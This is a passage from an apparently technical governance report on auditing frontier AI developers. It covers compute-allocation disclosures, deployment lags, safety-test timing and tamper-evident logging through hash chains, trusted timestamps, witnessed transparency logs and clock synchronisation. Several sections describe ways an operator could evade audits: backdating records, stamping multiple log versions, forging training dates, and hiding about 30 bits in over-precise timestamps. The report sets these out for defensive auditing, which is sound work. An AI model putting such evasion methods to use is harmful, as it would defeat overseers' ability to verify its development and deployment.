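The time window matters because a total in GPU-hours has no date, and many different jobs can produce the same total. One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries is a training job of 96,000 GPU-hours, which could be 4,000 chips for a day or 400 chips for ten days. An auditor who has the start and end times can tell which, provided the number of chips stayed the same. But the log table has only a tick in the time column, with no clock, time zone or margin of error, so two companies could both comply and still record the same moment as times that are hours apart.

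The company then converts hours on different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. It sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and estimates how much computing was idle, including spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. In an example disclosure, 64% of the computing goes to capabilities research and another 2% to customer use that later feeds into training. Serving other customers takes 19%, classifiers that look for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

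Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks. The company would also publish its method, the rates it used to convert between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 research projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. The disclosure would start in the company's safety framework under California's SB 53, but Dean and Larsen want it to move as soon as possible to somewhere with real liability, such as the company's financial reports.

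An outside auditor verifies all this. Dean and Larsen think a company with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic method, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company.

The public would see only fortnightly totals, which can't show when anything happened within a fortnight. Anthropic's 14-day wait is as long as one reporting period, so readers couldn't check it from the published figures. The auditor, with access to the database, could date events more precisely.

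### Checking a waiting period with the same database

Dean and Larsen explain in a short supplement how their records could verify waiting periods, which they call deployment lags. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor would need to establish that no internal job runs a restricted model. The auditor would also have to separate internal from external use, because a company could do AI research through its own public service, or a competitor's, and bring the results back inside. The records would have to cover all of the company's computing, or the forbidden work could run on chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

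The log table seems well suited to finding a model's first use in research. An auditor could find the earliest internal inference entry that names the model and links to an AI research job, then take the time window from that entry. The table is less useful for finding the day training ended. R&D entries don't require a model name, so nothing in a training job's entry identifies the checkpoint it produced. The sample names, such as "m6-preview", could also each refer to several sets of weights. Adding the checkpoint's hash to both inference and R&D entries would fix this.

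What has to be dated also depends on how the rule is worded. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines an X-month lag as a rule that a company may use only models X months old for AI research, or else only models no more capable than those it had trained X months before. An auditor needs a date for each model to apply the age rule. The capability rule also requires dated test results to show how capable the company's best model was X months earlier.

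They consider a cap on research computing about as good as a lag, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap also works with less accurate clocks. If every clock in the company is an hour fast, a fortnightly total includes one wrong hour out of 336, and the share going to research hardly changes. Under a lag, the same error could put a model's first use on the wrong side of a deadline.

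### Standards for AI logs

ISO and the IEC have been writing a general standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, whose status in December 2026 is a little unclear. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to an "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international edition is finished or nearly so, but lists the European version as a final draft.

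ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on, covers time in more detail than the AI Act's logging articles, although the final text may differ. Timestamps must have the accuracy and precision appropriate to the type of event and its role in the system's purpose. Entries should appear in the order the events happened, where technically feasible. The draft recommends the international date format, ISO 8601-1, and addresses how to determine the time zone if the timestamp omits it.

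ISO/IEC also want the technical documentation to "explain and justify the accuracy and precision of timestamps". BWF has no equivalent. Under the draft, a developer would have to explain how far to trust the clock as well as how many digits it prints. But the explanation goes in the documentation for the whole system, so someone who receives only the log won't see it. The draft also sets no figure for accuracy or precision, which makes sense for a standard that covers both hiring software and factory robots but leaves an auditor with no numerical limit to enforce.

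In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft uses "should" for including a timestamp in log entries and "shall" for its accuracy, so a developer could presumably leave some entries undated and still comply.

ISO/IEC 24970 is also mainly about AI systems in operation. Events that trigger a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and human intervention. The draft has a subclause on logging the development of machine learning models for auditability, but the suggested parts of an entry are general: a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. The list doesn't include a step number or a checkpoint hash, although a developer could put both in the data.

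A European companion standard, EN 18229-1, would connect this technical work to the AI Act. Smith explains that the European text contains the mapping to the Act that lets companies following the standard presume they comply. BSI, the British standards body, issued a draft for comment, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, on 28 May 2026. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the standard covers which events to log, monitoring after a product goes on sale, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. The logging duties in question do not cover training runs, so even a finished EN 18229-1 would leave most of the records relevant to this report without a common format.

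### Carrying the BWF fields over

The mapping below is an inference from how BWF works and from what the AI tools and proposals leave out.

| In a BWF file | AI counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| OriginationDate and OriginationTime | Date and time in UTC | Time zone always known |
| TimeReference | Tokens processed so far and step number | Counts the work done instead of the time since midnight |
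| Sample rate, in the format chunk | Tokens per step | Can change during a run |
| Originator and OriginatorReference | Identifier for the run, plus a number for each restart | One run has many entries |
| UMID | Hash of the checkpoint | Anyone with the checkpoint can recompute it |
| CodingHistory | Parent checkpoint and each later round of training | Every line has a date |
| No field | Clock source and stated error | New |

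A token count is less like TimeReference than it appears in the table. TimeReference comes from the recorder's clock, so it can't contradict that clock. The training software produces the token count, which would be the same if the machine had no clock. If an AI log records both a time and a token count, an auditor can therefore check one against the other as separate measurements.

Tokens are a better unit than steps for this purpose. In a 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's researchers explained that they began training their largest model with 4 million tokens in each step, then went to 8 million and later to 16 million. A step near the end of that run was four times as much work as one at the start. Tokens also convert to the unit in the EU's threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so a model with 405 billion weights,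 like Meta's, reaches 10^25 operations after

10^25 / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens.

Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model crossed the threshold a little over a quarter of the way through training. If the log links token counts to UTC, an auditor can look up the date when that happened.

Even a token count doesn't work for every kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing an attempt takes fewer operations per token than learning from it, so the log would need a separate token count for each. Dean and Larsen class the attempts as internal inference, so one training run could appear in the database under two workload types. A shared run identifier would let the auditor link the entries.

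The clock field could be as simple as "GPS receiver, within 1 millisecond" or "server clock, last checked 3 May, within 2 seconds". It could also hold readings from two clocks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later ask for the data behind any hash to be checked. The operator and the auditor would receive the hashes at almost the same time, and each could add a timestamp. A large gap between the timestamps would show that at least one clock was wrong.

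The design by Cankaya and colleagues also gives a reason not to copy BWF's fine resolution. They count precise timestamps among the data an operator could use to smuggle information out of a monitored building, because nobody outside can verify the last digits. If an auditor can check a time only to the nearest second and the log prints nanoseconds, the operator can choose nine digits in every entry, enough to hide about 30 bits. Each entry therefore needs only as many digits as its stated error justifies.

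### Why one start time is not enough

Audio is sampled at a fixed rate, apart from slight drift, so an editor who knows when a recording began can work out the time of any other moment in it from the sample number. An AI training run does not proceed at a fixed rate. Meta's "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, or about one every three hours, and another 47 planned ones. It also reports that training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day because of midday heat.

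Besides delaying later steps, an interruption can make a run repeat earlier ones. If the software saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and a chip fails at step 41,350, training resumes from the checkpoint at step 41,000 and repeats the next 350 steps. Step 41,200 then happens twice, perhaps hours apart. A step number alone can't identify the moment, so the mapping includes a number for each restart.

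The log therefore needs many anchors, which are entries that record the UTC time, token count and step number together. Sensible places for them are every start, stop and saved checkpoint, and regular intervals in between. If one anchor puts step 41,000 at 10:00:00 and the next puts step 41,500 at 12:46:40, an auditor who assumes a steady pace can estimate that step 41,250 happened at 11:23:20. If the run stalled between the anchors, the estimate could be off by more than an hour, but step 41,250 must still fall between the two recorded times if both anchors are right.

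Anchors would take up very little space. One entry per hour over Meta's 54 days would come to 1,296 entries, and a stop and a restart for each of the 466 interruptions would add 932. At 200 bytes each, all the entries would take up less than half a megabyte, compared with 810 gigabytes for one copy of the model's weights at two bytes per weight.

Dean and Larsen's fortnightly totals would need anchors too. Suppose their 96,000 GPU-hour job spans eight days and a reporting period ends halfway through. If the log recorded only the start and end, the company would probably put 48,000 GPU-hours in each report. But if the chips worked steadily for the first four days, broke down for three and worked again on the last, the job used 76,800 GPU-hours in the earlier period and 19,200 in the later one. Dean and Larsen count downtime as idle, so the even split would also make the chips look busy on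 days when they were down.

### Checking a run against the speed of its chips

An auditor can use the number of operations in a training run to test whether its dates are possible. The calculation is the same as for the EU threshold, except that each chip's peak speed is multiplied by its utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful training. With 20,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. Meta reported utilisation between 38% and 43% for Llama 3, so 40% is realistic. If the operator claims to have finished in five days, the chips would have had to run at 116% of their peak, so something in the record must be wrong.

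This check limits how early an operator can claim the waiting period began. Suppose the run started at midnight on 10 February and ended on 24 February, but the operator wants the wait to begin on the 15th. Even at 100% of peak, the run could not have finished before the evening of 15 February. At 45%, which is still better than Meta managed, it would have finished on 22 February. An operator making a believable claim could therefore move the start of the wait forward by less than two days, provided the auditor has the right start date and number of chips.

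The log also has to record the number format. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the peak were 2 × 10^15, the five-day claim would need 58% utilisation, which is high but no longer impossible. Without a record of the format, an operator whose claim failed the check might falsely say afterwards that it had trained in 8-bit.

Overstated run lengths are harder to catch. A claimed 30-day run on the same chips at the original peak speed would need average utilisation of only 19%, which the operator could blame on breakdowns. Anchors would then have to show the token count not rising for days at a time. The check also can't detect that an operator has moved an entire run from March to February, because the run's length stays the same. Because the check tests one run at a time, finding jobs missing from the log requires compute accounting, which comes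 later.

### Did the safety test come before the release?

The earlier audit question was whether a developer had tested a model before releasing it on 10 May, given an evaluation log that dates a safety test to 8 May. Four invented logs, with hashes shortened to four characters, show how the fields would help answer it.

The scheduler keeps UTC and has a stated error of one second. It lists a training job that ended at 05:30 on 8 May, an evaluation job from 09:00 to 12:10 the same day, a second training job from 01:00 to 04:30 on 9 May, and a second evaluation job from 11:26 to 14:58 on 10 May.

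The training log shows that the earlier job saved checkpoint a41f at step 18,000. The job on 9 May resumed from a41f, trained for another 600 steps and saved c93e. The deployment log records the release of c93e at 15:00 UTC on 10 May, with a stated error of five minutes.

The evaluation log has no time zone. It lists a test of a41f that started at 10:54 on 8 May and a test of c93e that ran from 13:20 to 16:52 on 10 May. Taken at face value, these times put the end of the c93e test almost two hours after the release.

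The auditor starts with the evaluation clock. That clock puts the start of both the first and second tests 1 hour 54 minutes later than the scheduler's list does. The server is in Paris, two hours ahead of UTC in May, so its clock must be six minutes slow. The gap is the same on both days, so drift isn't a problem. The corrected end time for the test of c93e is 14:58 UTC.

That is two minutes before the release, but the deployment clock may be wrong by five minutes, so the order is still uncertain. Another shared event resolves the uncertainty. The deployment server fetched c93e from a storage system that uses the same clock as the scheduler. The storage system recorded the transfer at 14:50 and the deployment server recorded it at 14:46, so the deployment clock was four minutes slow and the release took place at 15:04.

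| UTC | Event | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May, 05:30 | Training job ends, leaving checkpoint a41f | Scheduler, training |
| 8 May, 09:00 to 12:10 | Safety test of a41f | Scheduler, evaluation |
| 9 May, 01:00 to 04:30 | Further training turns a41f into c93e | Scheduler, training |
| 10 May, 11:26 to 14:58 | Safety test of c93e | Scheduler, evaluation |
| 10 May, 15:04 | Release of c93e | Deployment, storage |

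If the logs are accurate, the developer tested the released model six minutes before releasing it. The test on 8 May covered different weights. An auditor would probably also ask whether anyone read the results of the later test before the release, but none of the four logs can show that.

If the evaluation log had used model names instead of hashes, it would have listed both tests under the same name as the release, such as "m6-preview". The 8 May test would then have seemed to cover the released model with two days to spare, and the auditor would have had no reason to check the clocks.

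## How can a log entry be bound to a time so that later changes show?

The four logs in the May example agreed with one another, but the operator could still edit all four a month later. Paper records are harder to change unnoticed. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took the laboratory notebook as their model. Scientists write dated entries one after another on numbered, sewn-in pages, and a notary or manager stamps the book at intervals, so a page added later leaves traces. Because someone can change a digital file without leaving traces, Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to tie the date to the data itself.

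"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", in which a client sends a document to a service that records the date and keeps a copy. This method has four faults. The service can read the document, long documents take a lot of time to send and space to store, the service may damage or lose its copy, and it may conspire with the client to record a false date.

A hash fixes the first two faults. The client sends only the hash, which with the common SHA-256 method is 32 bytes long even for an 810-gigabyte checkpoint. A digital signature fixes the third, because the service can add the date to the hash, sign both, send them back and keep nothing. The fourth is harder to fix, and most of the methods below are attempts to fix it.

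### Chaining the hashes

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(n) = hash(entry n, h(n − 1))

If someone alters entry 40 in a hash-chained log of 2,000 entries, its hash changes, and so do the 1,960 hashes after it. An auditor who kept only the last hash would notice. But a computer can recalculate 2,000 hashes in a fraction of a second, so the chain proves nothing about dates unless someone outside the operator's organization holds one of the later hashes.

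Haber and Stornetta's service chains the requests of all its clients. Each certificate contains a number, a time, the client's identity and hash, and details of the previous certificate. The service also tells each client who came next. A sceptic can ask the next client for its certificate, which must contain the disputed hash, and can follow the chain for as long as they like.

The service can't easily backdate a certificate, because the certificates that should follow it are already in other people's hands. It can't postdate one either, because it would need the requests that arrive just before the later date, which it doesn't have yet. It can cheat only by inventing a chain of false clients so long that a sceptic gives up checking it. The method needs a busy service, because it dates a document only to the interval between the requests before and after it.

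Their other scheme needs no central service. The hash itself selects *k* witnesses from a public directory, and each witness signs the hash together with the time. A cheater has to find a hash that selects only dishonest witnesses. If a tenth of the people in the directory are dishonest and *k* is 30, that takes about 10^30 attempts. Haber and Stornetta point out that a cheater would also need a plausible document behind the hash, but this is no obstacle with AI weights, because changing the last digit of one weight gives a new hash and a model that works just as well. An AI version would therefore have to rely on a large *k* alone.

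### Keys that the logging machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with an attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log. A journal version followed in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine, which in an audit could belong to the auditor. It uses the key to calculate a code for the first entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key:

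key(n + 1) = hash(key(n))

An intruder who breaks in at 14:00 finds only the current key. Because a hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't work out earlier keys from it and so can't forge the code for an entry from 13:00. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every entry. The intruder can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will find the gap when it next checks the log. From 14:00 on, the intruder can write anything, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent that.

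This protects an honest operator from a hacker or a disgruntled employee. It does much less for an auditor who suspects the operator, because an operator who controls the machine from the first day can copy the first key before the machine erases it, and later use it to rebuild the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey designed the scheme for machines that are often offline. A machine with a fast, reliable connection can simply send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most data centres have such a connection, and an operator that wants to keep its entries private could send their hashes instead.

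They also suggest that machines write each other's latest hash into their logs. If a training cluster and an evaluation server did this every hour, an auditor could tell which entries came before each exchange without trusting either clock. An operator that owns both machines could rewrite both logs, so the exchange is stronger evidence if one of the machines belongs to someone else, such as a cloud provider.

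### One root for a million entries

A long chain is slow to check. An auditor needs almost a million steps to connect entry 40 to a hash that an outsider received after entry 1,000,000. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) cut this to about 20 by arranging the hashes in a type of tree that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used for another purpose.

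In a tree of four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, the software hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D together to get CD, and AB and CD together to get a single value called the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the operator gives the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the root.

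Each doubling of the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof:

log2(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, and 20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The proof must also include whether each hash goes on the left or the right. Each of the 2,228 anchors estimated earlier for Meta's Llama 3 run would need a proof of 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. The operator can prove one entry this way and keep the rest private.

If an entry contains little more than a date, a model name and "pass" or "fail", anyone with its hash can work out the contents by hashing likely combinations until one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and showing that number only to the auditor.

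A tree preserves the order of entries only if the software adds them in order. VTL, a draft specification posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body) in September 2026, sorts the hashes before building the tree, so the root shows which entries are in a batch but not their order. Bayer and colleagues recommend a simple chain where the exact sequence matters, as in a laboratory notebook. A training log is a similar case.

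They imagined using the methods together. A company would chain its own records and send a summary hash to a shared service, which would build a tree from many companies' hashes and have many people witness the root. The root could also be printed in a newspaper advertisement and end up on library microfilm, where nobody could change every copy. An AI operator should sign its summary hash before sending it, so that the operator can't later deny the hash is its own.

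The operator can rewrite everything a hash covers until it sends that hash to someone outside the organization. Sending a hash every hour instead of every midnight cuts the time its staff have to fabricate a record of a test from up to a day to at most an hour.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp is the most established way to lodge a hash. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The client sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the same hash, a serial number and the time in UTC. Unlike BWF's bext block, the token may also state how accurate the time is.

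An auditor needs the accuracy to put two tokens in order. The times have to differ by more than the two accuracies added together:

t2 − t1 > a1 + a2

If both tokens are accurate to one second, times of 15:00:00 and 15:00:03 show which token came first, but times of 15:00:00 and 15:00:01.5 do not. An authority can also set a flag to promise that its own tokens are always in the right order.

The auditor has to trust that the authority's clock is right and that its signing key has stayed secret. The clock could be wrong for reasons explained later. A thief who steals the key in 2029 can sign tokens dated 2027, so Adams and colleagues say nobody should then trust any token signed with it, even an old one. A list of all the tokens the authority issued may help auditors tell real tokens from false ones. A second token from a different authority also helps, because the thief would need both keys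 to backdate an entry.

Computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses in old hash methods, so the owner of a token has to get a new timestamp before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed timestamping only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by requiring the new timestamp to cover the document and the certificate together. Otherwise, someone who has learned to make two documents with the same hash could substitute one for the other. An AI operator would therefore have to keep a checkpoint's weights to renew its timestamp.

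Under RFC 3161, an operator could also write ten versions of a log, get a valid timestamp for each, and later show the auditor whichever version suited it. The timestamping authority must not examine the hash, apart from its length, and must leave the client's identity out of the token. This gap matters more in an audit than in most other uses of RFC 3161.

### Qualified timestamps in the EU

Under EU law, courts presume that a "qualified" electronic timestamp has the right date and time and that the data has not changed since (*Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, Better Regulation, 2024). In practice, whoever disputes the date has to show that it is wrong. Courts can't reject other electronic timestamps solely because they are not qualified, but a party relying on one doesn't get this presumption.

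Better Regulation's *Article 42 Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps* (2024) lists the conditions. The provider must bind the time to the data so that nobody can reasonably change the data undetected, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and sign or seal the result. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, noted in 2016 guidance that the presumption holds throughout the EU, so an operator in France could use a provider in Estonia.

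The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists standards for qualified timestamps, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet Article 42. The provider must keep its signing key in a certified secure device, scan its network for weaknesses at least every quarter and have a penetration test at least once a year. It must also support the RFC 3161 procedure over an encrypted web connection, so an operator could use the same software for qualified and ordinary timestamps.

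The AI Act's logging articles don't require qualified timestamps, but an operator could get one for the root of its training log and attach it to a notice to the Commission. The presumption would cover the date of the root and the integrity of the log since then, but not whether the entries were true when they were made.

### Public logs and independent witnesses

A public append-only log makes it harder to keep ten versions in reserve. Its owner can add entries but not change or remove them, and anyone can see how many there are. If an operator submitted ten roots for the same day, an auditor would see all ten and ask why there was more than one.

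The log's owner could still cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Outside witnesses are meant to prevent this. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, the log sends a witness its new root and size, along with a proof that the new tree contains all of the old one. The proof has at most 63 hashes, or about 2 kilobytes. The witness checks the proof against the last root it signed for that log. If the log has only grown, the witness stores the new root and returns a timestamped signature. A witness has to store only one root per log, so an organisation could watch many logs with little storage.

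The protection depends on people sharing witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, wrote that if two parties trust entirely different witnesses, the log could show each party a different tree without anyone noticing. The protocol's text still lists as undecided how monitors (people who watch a log for suspicious entries) get the witnessed roots.

Witnesses must also be independent of the operator. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for records of AI decisions, requires a witness to have a separate identity as well as a different key, because one company can hold many keys. The person checking the record must also have accepted the witness as independent.

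Operators might not need a log built for AI. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes a ledger that registers signed statements and issues receipts for them. The paper's stated scope is software supply chains, but the ledger works the same way whatever the statements are about.

| Method | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | What can still go wrong |
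|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that stays with the operator | The operator | The operator rebuilds the whole chain |
| Schneier and Kelsey's erased keys | The logging machine, until someone takes it over | The operator keeps a copy of the first key |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority's clock and key | The operator stamps several versions |
| Qualified EU timestamp | The same, with legal requirements and supervision | The same |
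| Root printed in a newspaper | Libraries that keep old copies | The date is good only to the day |
| Public log with witnesses | Enough honest witnesses, shared with others | The log shows different trees to separate groups |

### "No later than" and "no earlier than"

Giving a record's hash to an outside party shows that the record existed by a certain time, but not how old it was by then. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that if any amount of time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. For example, an operator could write an entry in March and have it stamped in May.

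To show that a record is no older than a certain time, its author has to include something that nobody could have known earlier. Kidnappers do this when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. For a log entry, a public random number works better than a headline, because nobody can guess it and software can check it. Services such as the drand network and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's randomness beacon publish these numbers at regular intervals.

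For example, the safety test of checkpoint c93e runs from 11:26 to 14:58 UTC on 10 May. At 11:25:00 a public service publishes a random number, R. The evaluation software writes R into its entry, together with the hash of c93e and, at the end, the result. The operator hashes the entry and gets a trusted timestamp of 15:01:00, accurate to one second, from a timestamping authority. Nobody could have written the complete entry before 11:25:00, because R didn't exist yet. The entry must have existed by 15:01:01, before the release at 15:04, because the authority had its hash.

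These bounds apply to the record and not to the test. Suppose the staff really tested c93e on the evening of 9 May, or never tested it. At 14:59 on 10 May they could still write an entry with R, the hash and the word "passed", and both bounds would hold. Abak makes the same point about signatures: someone with a valid key can sign a false report. (Entries that are false when written have a section of their own.)

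The operator had hashed c93e by the upper bound, 15:01:01, so the training computation that produced it must have finished by then.

This helps check when a waiting period started. In the earlier example, training ended on 1 March 2027 but the operator claimed 1 February. An auditor could ask for a timestamp from around 1 February on the hash of the model now in use. The operator wouldn't have one, because those weights didn't exist then.

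The end of the waiting period is harder to establish, because the operator may first use the system on 10 April but log the date as 30 April. Including a random number generated on 30 April in the log would show only that somebody wrote the entry on or after that day. The number would have to affect the computation itself to support the later date.

### Could a random number date a training run?

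Haber and Stornetta noticed that timestamping can set both the earliest and latest possible times for an event if the stamping is part of the event. Their example was a telephone switch that needs linking information from the previous call before it can process the next one. They weren't writing about AI, so applying this idea to AI training is this report's inference.

Training software usually shuffles its data in an order set by a number called a seed. If the seed came from R, nobody could have known the order before R was published. A different order produces different weights, so an auditor could rerun part of the training from a saved checkpoint and see whether the data in R's order leads to the next recorded checkpoint.

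An operator that had already trained on the data in some other order could cheat by waiting for R and then rearranging its original data list so that shuffling it with R gave exactly the order already used. To prevent this, the operator must submit hashes of the data list and the shuffling program before R appears.

The 600 steps that turned a41f into c93e on 9 May could then have this timetable:

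| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:50 | Operator lodges hashes of a41f, the data list and the program |
| 00:55 | Public service publishes R |
| 01:00 to 04:30 | Training runs in the order that R determines |
| 04:40 | Operator lodges hashes of c93e and the checkpoints in between |

If re-execution confirms the checkpoints, the training took place between 00:55 and 04:40, even if the clocks on the training cluster were off by days.

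The auditor wouldn't have to repeat all 600 steps. Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, which gives 12 segments. If it secretly did nine of them before 00:55 in another order, those nine should fail. An auditor who picks two segments at random would miss all nine with a probability of

(3/12) × (2/11) ≈ 4.5%.

An operator that did only one segment early would escape detection five times out of six, but it would gain little, since eleven-twelfths of the work would still fall inside the window.

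For a run that starts from scratch, R should also determine the random starting weights. Otherwise the operator could start from weights it had trained in secret. A run of several weeks could use a new random number every day, so that each day's work has its own time window.

Rerunning training on different chips often gives slightly different results because of rounding. A different data order should change the results much more, but someone would have to test this on large runs. The method also can't rule out that the operator secretly trained a similar model earlier, but to pass off old training as new, the operator would have to redo most of the computation. A random number could date a particular job that uses the model in the same way, but it couldn't show that this was the model's first use, because the operator might not have recorded an earlier job.

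### Two systems with measured costs

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that records every job in an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a model. The platform hashes the data, the starting model, the finished model and the measurements, and signs the record. Developers can submit data and settings but can't run their own code, so they can't interfere with the record.

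On a computer with a single consumer graphics card, making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average. Training took from 13 seconds for five passes through the data to 231 seconds for a hundred. The record added about 3% to the time of the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to the longest. These models were tiny, and larger ones would take longer to hash. A program that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need almost seven minutes for one 810-gigabyte checkpoint, though an operator could divide the file among many processors and combine the hashes in a tree.

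The records depend on the platform and its single signing key, so the platform's owner or anyone who stole the key could forge them. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave public transparency logs to future work, so an outsider could not independently check a record's date. The platform would also accept deliberately poisoned data as long as the files had the right format. It supports only a few kinds of training in one software library, and a developer of large models would probably find the ban on custom code unacceptable. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version.

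Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, studied a different weakness, the risk of losing a record between a decision and its storage on disk. The system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks requests to an AI model against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. If it sends the receipt before the disk has stored the record, a power cut can erase the record. Waiting for the disk avoids this but delays the user. Each receipt therefore shows whether the record was safely stored when the receipt was issued. Beshane rebuilt the system after the released prototype of an earlier version failed to reproduce its published performance.

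| On an Apple M4 Pro, four threads | Requests per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 1,717,597 | 0.001 milliseconds |
| Signed receipt, record not yet safely stored | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Signed receipt after the record is safely stored | about 242 | 16 milliseconds |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. More threads didn't help, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order. This hardly matters for a training log, because all 2,228 anchors from the Llama 3 example would take about nine seconds at 242 records a second. It would matter for a busy chatbot, since that rate allows only 21 million records a day.

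RuntimeGuard also gathers records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the one before. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking that one record belonged to it took about 4 microseconds.

Beshane acknowledges several gaps. Without an outside witness, whoever holds the signing key can drop records before they go into a tree or show different histories to different people. An operator can also restore an older copy of the whole log, which will still pass the internal checks. A user who kept a receipt could challenge the operator to produce the missing record, but a training log has no users to collect receipts. The system also doesn't verify timestamps from other programs. If a server's clock is four days slow, its records still get valid signatures and enter the tree with dates four days too early.

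## Whose clock is used, and how could it be wrong or altered?

### From a quartz crystal to a national laboratory

A server keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and its operating system converts the count into a date and time. When the server starts, it reads the date from a battery-powered clock on its circuit board and counts from there.

Servers slip out of step just as audio recorders do. Engineers describe the error with two numbers. Offset is how far a clock is from a reference now, and drift is how fast that gap changes. A crystal that runs 20 parts per million fast gains

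86,400 × 20 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day,

and would be about 104 seconds ahead after 60 days if nothing corrected it.

The correction usually comes over the network. Mills's *Network Time Protocol Version 4 Reference and Implementation Guide* describes the Network Time Protocol (NTP) as a widely used way to synchronise internet machines with UTC from national standards laboratories. NTP servers form a hierarchy. Primary servers take their time directly from a reference, usually a satellite receiver or an atomic clock. Other servers get the time from primary servers and pass it on to ordinary machines. The IETF's draft of the next version, *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2025), calls a server's distance from the reference its "stratum".

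Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time, and a receiver that picks up four of them can calculate its position and the time. Ground stations keep the satellites' clocks synchronized with laboratory clocks. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris calculates the reference time, UTC, from several hundred atomic clocks in laboratories around the world. It publishes the result afterwards, so in the meantime each laboratory distributes its own close approximation.

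Many data centres also use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). Its messages work much like NTP's, but the network cards and switches record the times in hardware, which removes the unpredictable delays that software adds. NTP is typically accurate to within milliseconds over the public internet, while PTP can be accurate to less than a microsecond on a well-equipped local network. Every machine in a PTP network follows one master clock, so if that clock is an hour slow, every server will be an hour slow, even if their clocks agree with one another to the microsecond.

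An AI operator does not control the laboratories and satellites, but it does control almost everything downstream of them: the antenna on the roof, the master clock, the choice of time servers and the settings on each machine.

### Measuring the gap between two clocks

A machine that asks a server for the time has to account for how long the messages take to travel. The current standard, *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), uses four clock readings to do this. The client sends a request at t0 on its own clock. The server receives it at t1 and replies at t2, both on the server's clock. The client receives the reply at t3 on its own clock.

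Let *θ* be the offset, meaning how far the server's clock is ahead of the client's. Let *a* be the travel time of the request and *b* that of the reply. Then

t1 − t0 = *a* + *θ*

t2 − t3 = *θ* − *b*

Adding the two lines gives 2*θ* + *a* − *b*. If the journeys take equally long, *a* and *b* cancel, and

*θ* = ((t1 − t0) + (t2 − t3)) / 2.

The round-trip delay is the time the client waited, less the time the server spent on its answer:

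delay = (t3 − t0) − (t2 − t1) = *a* + *b*.

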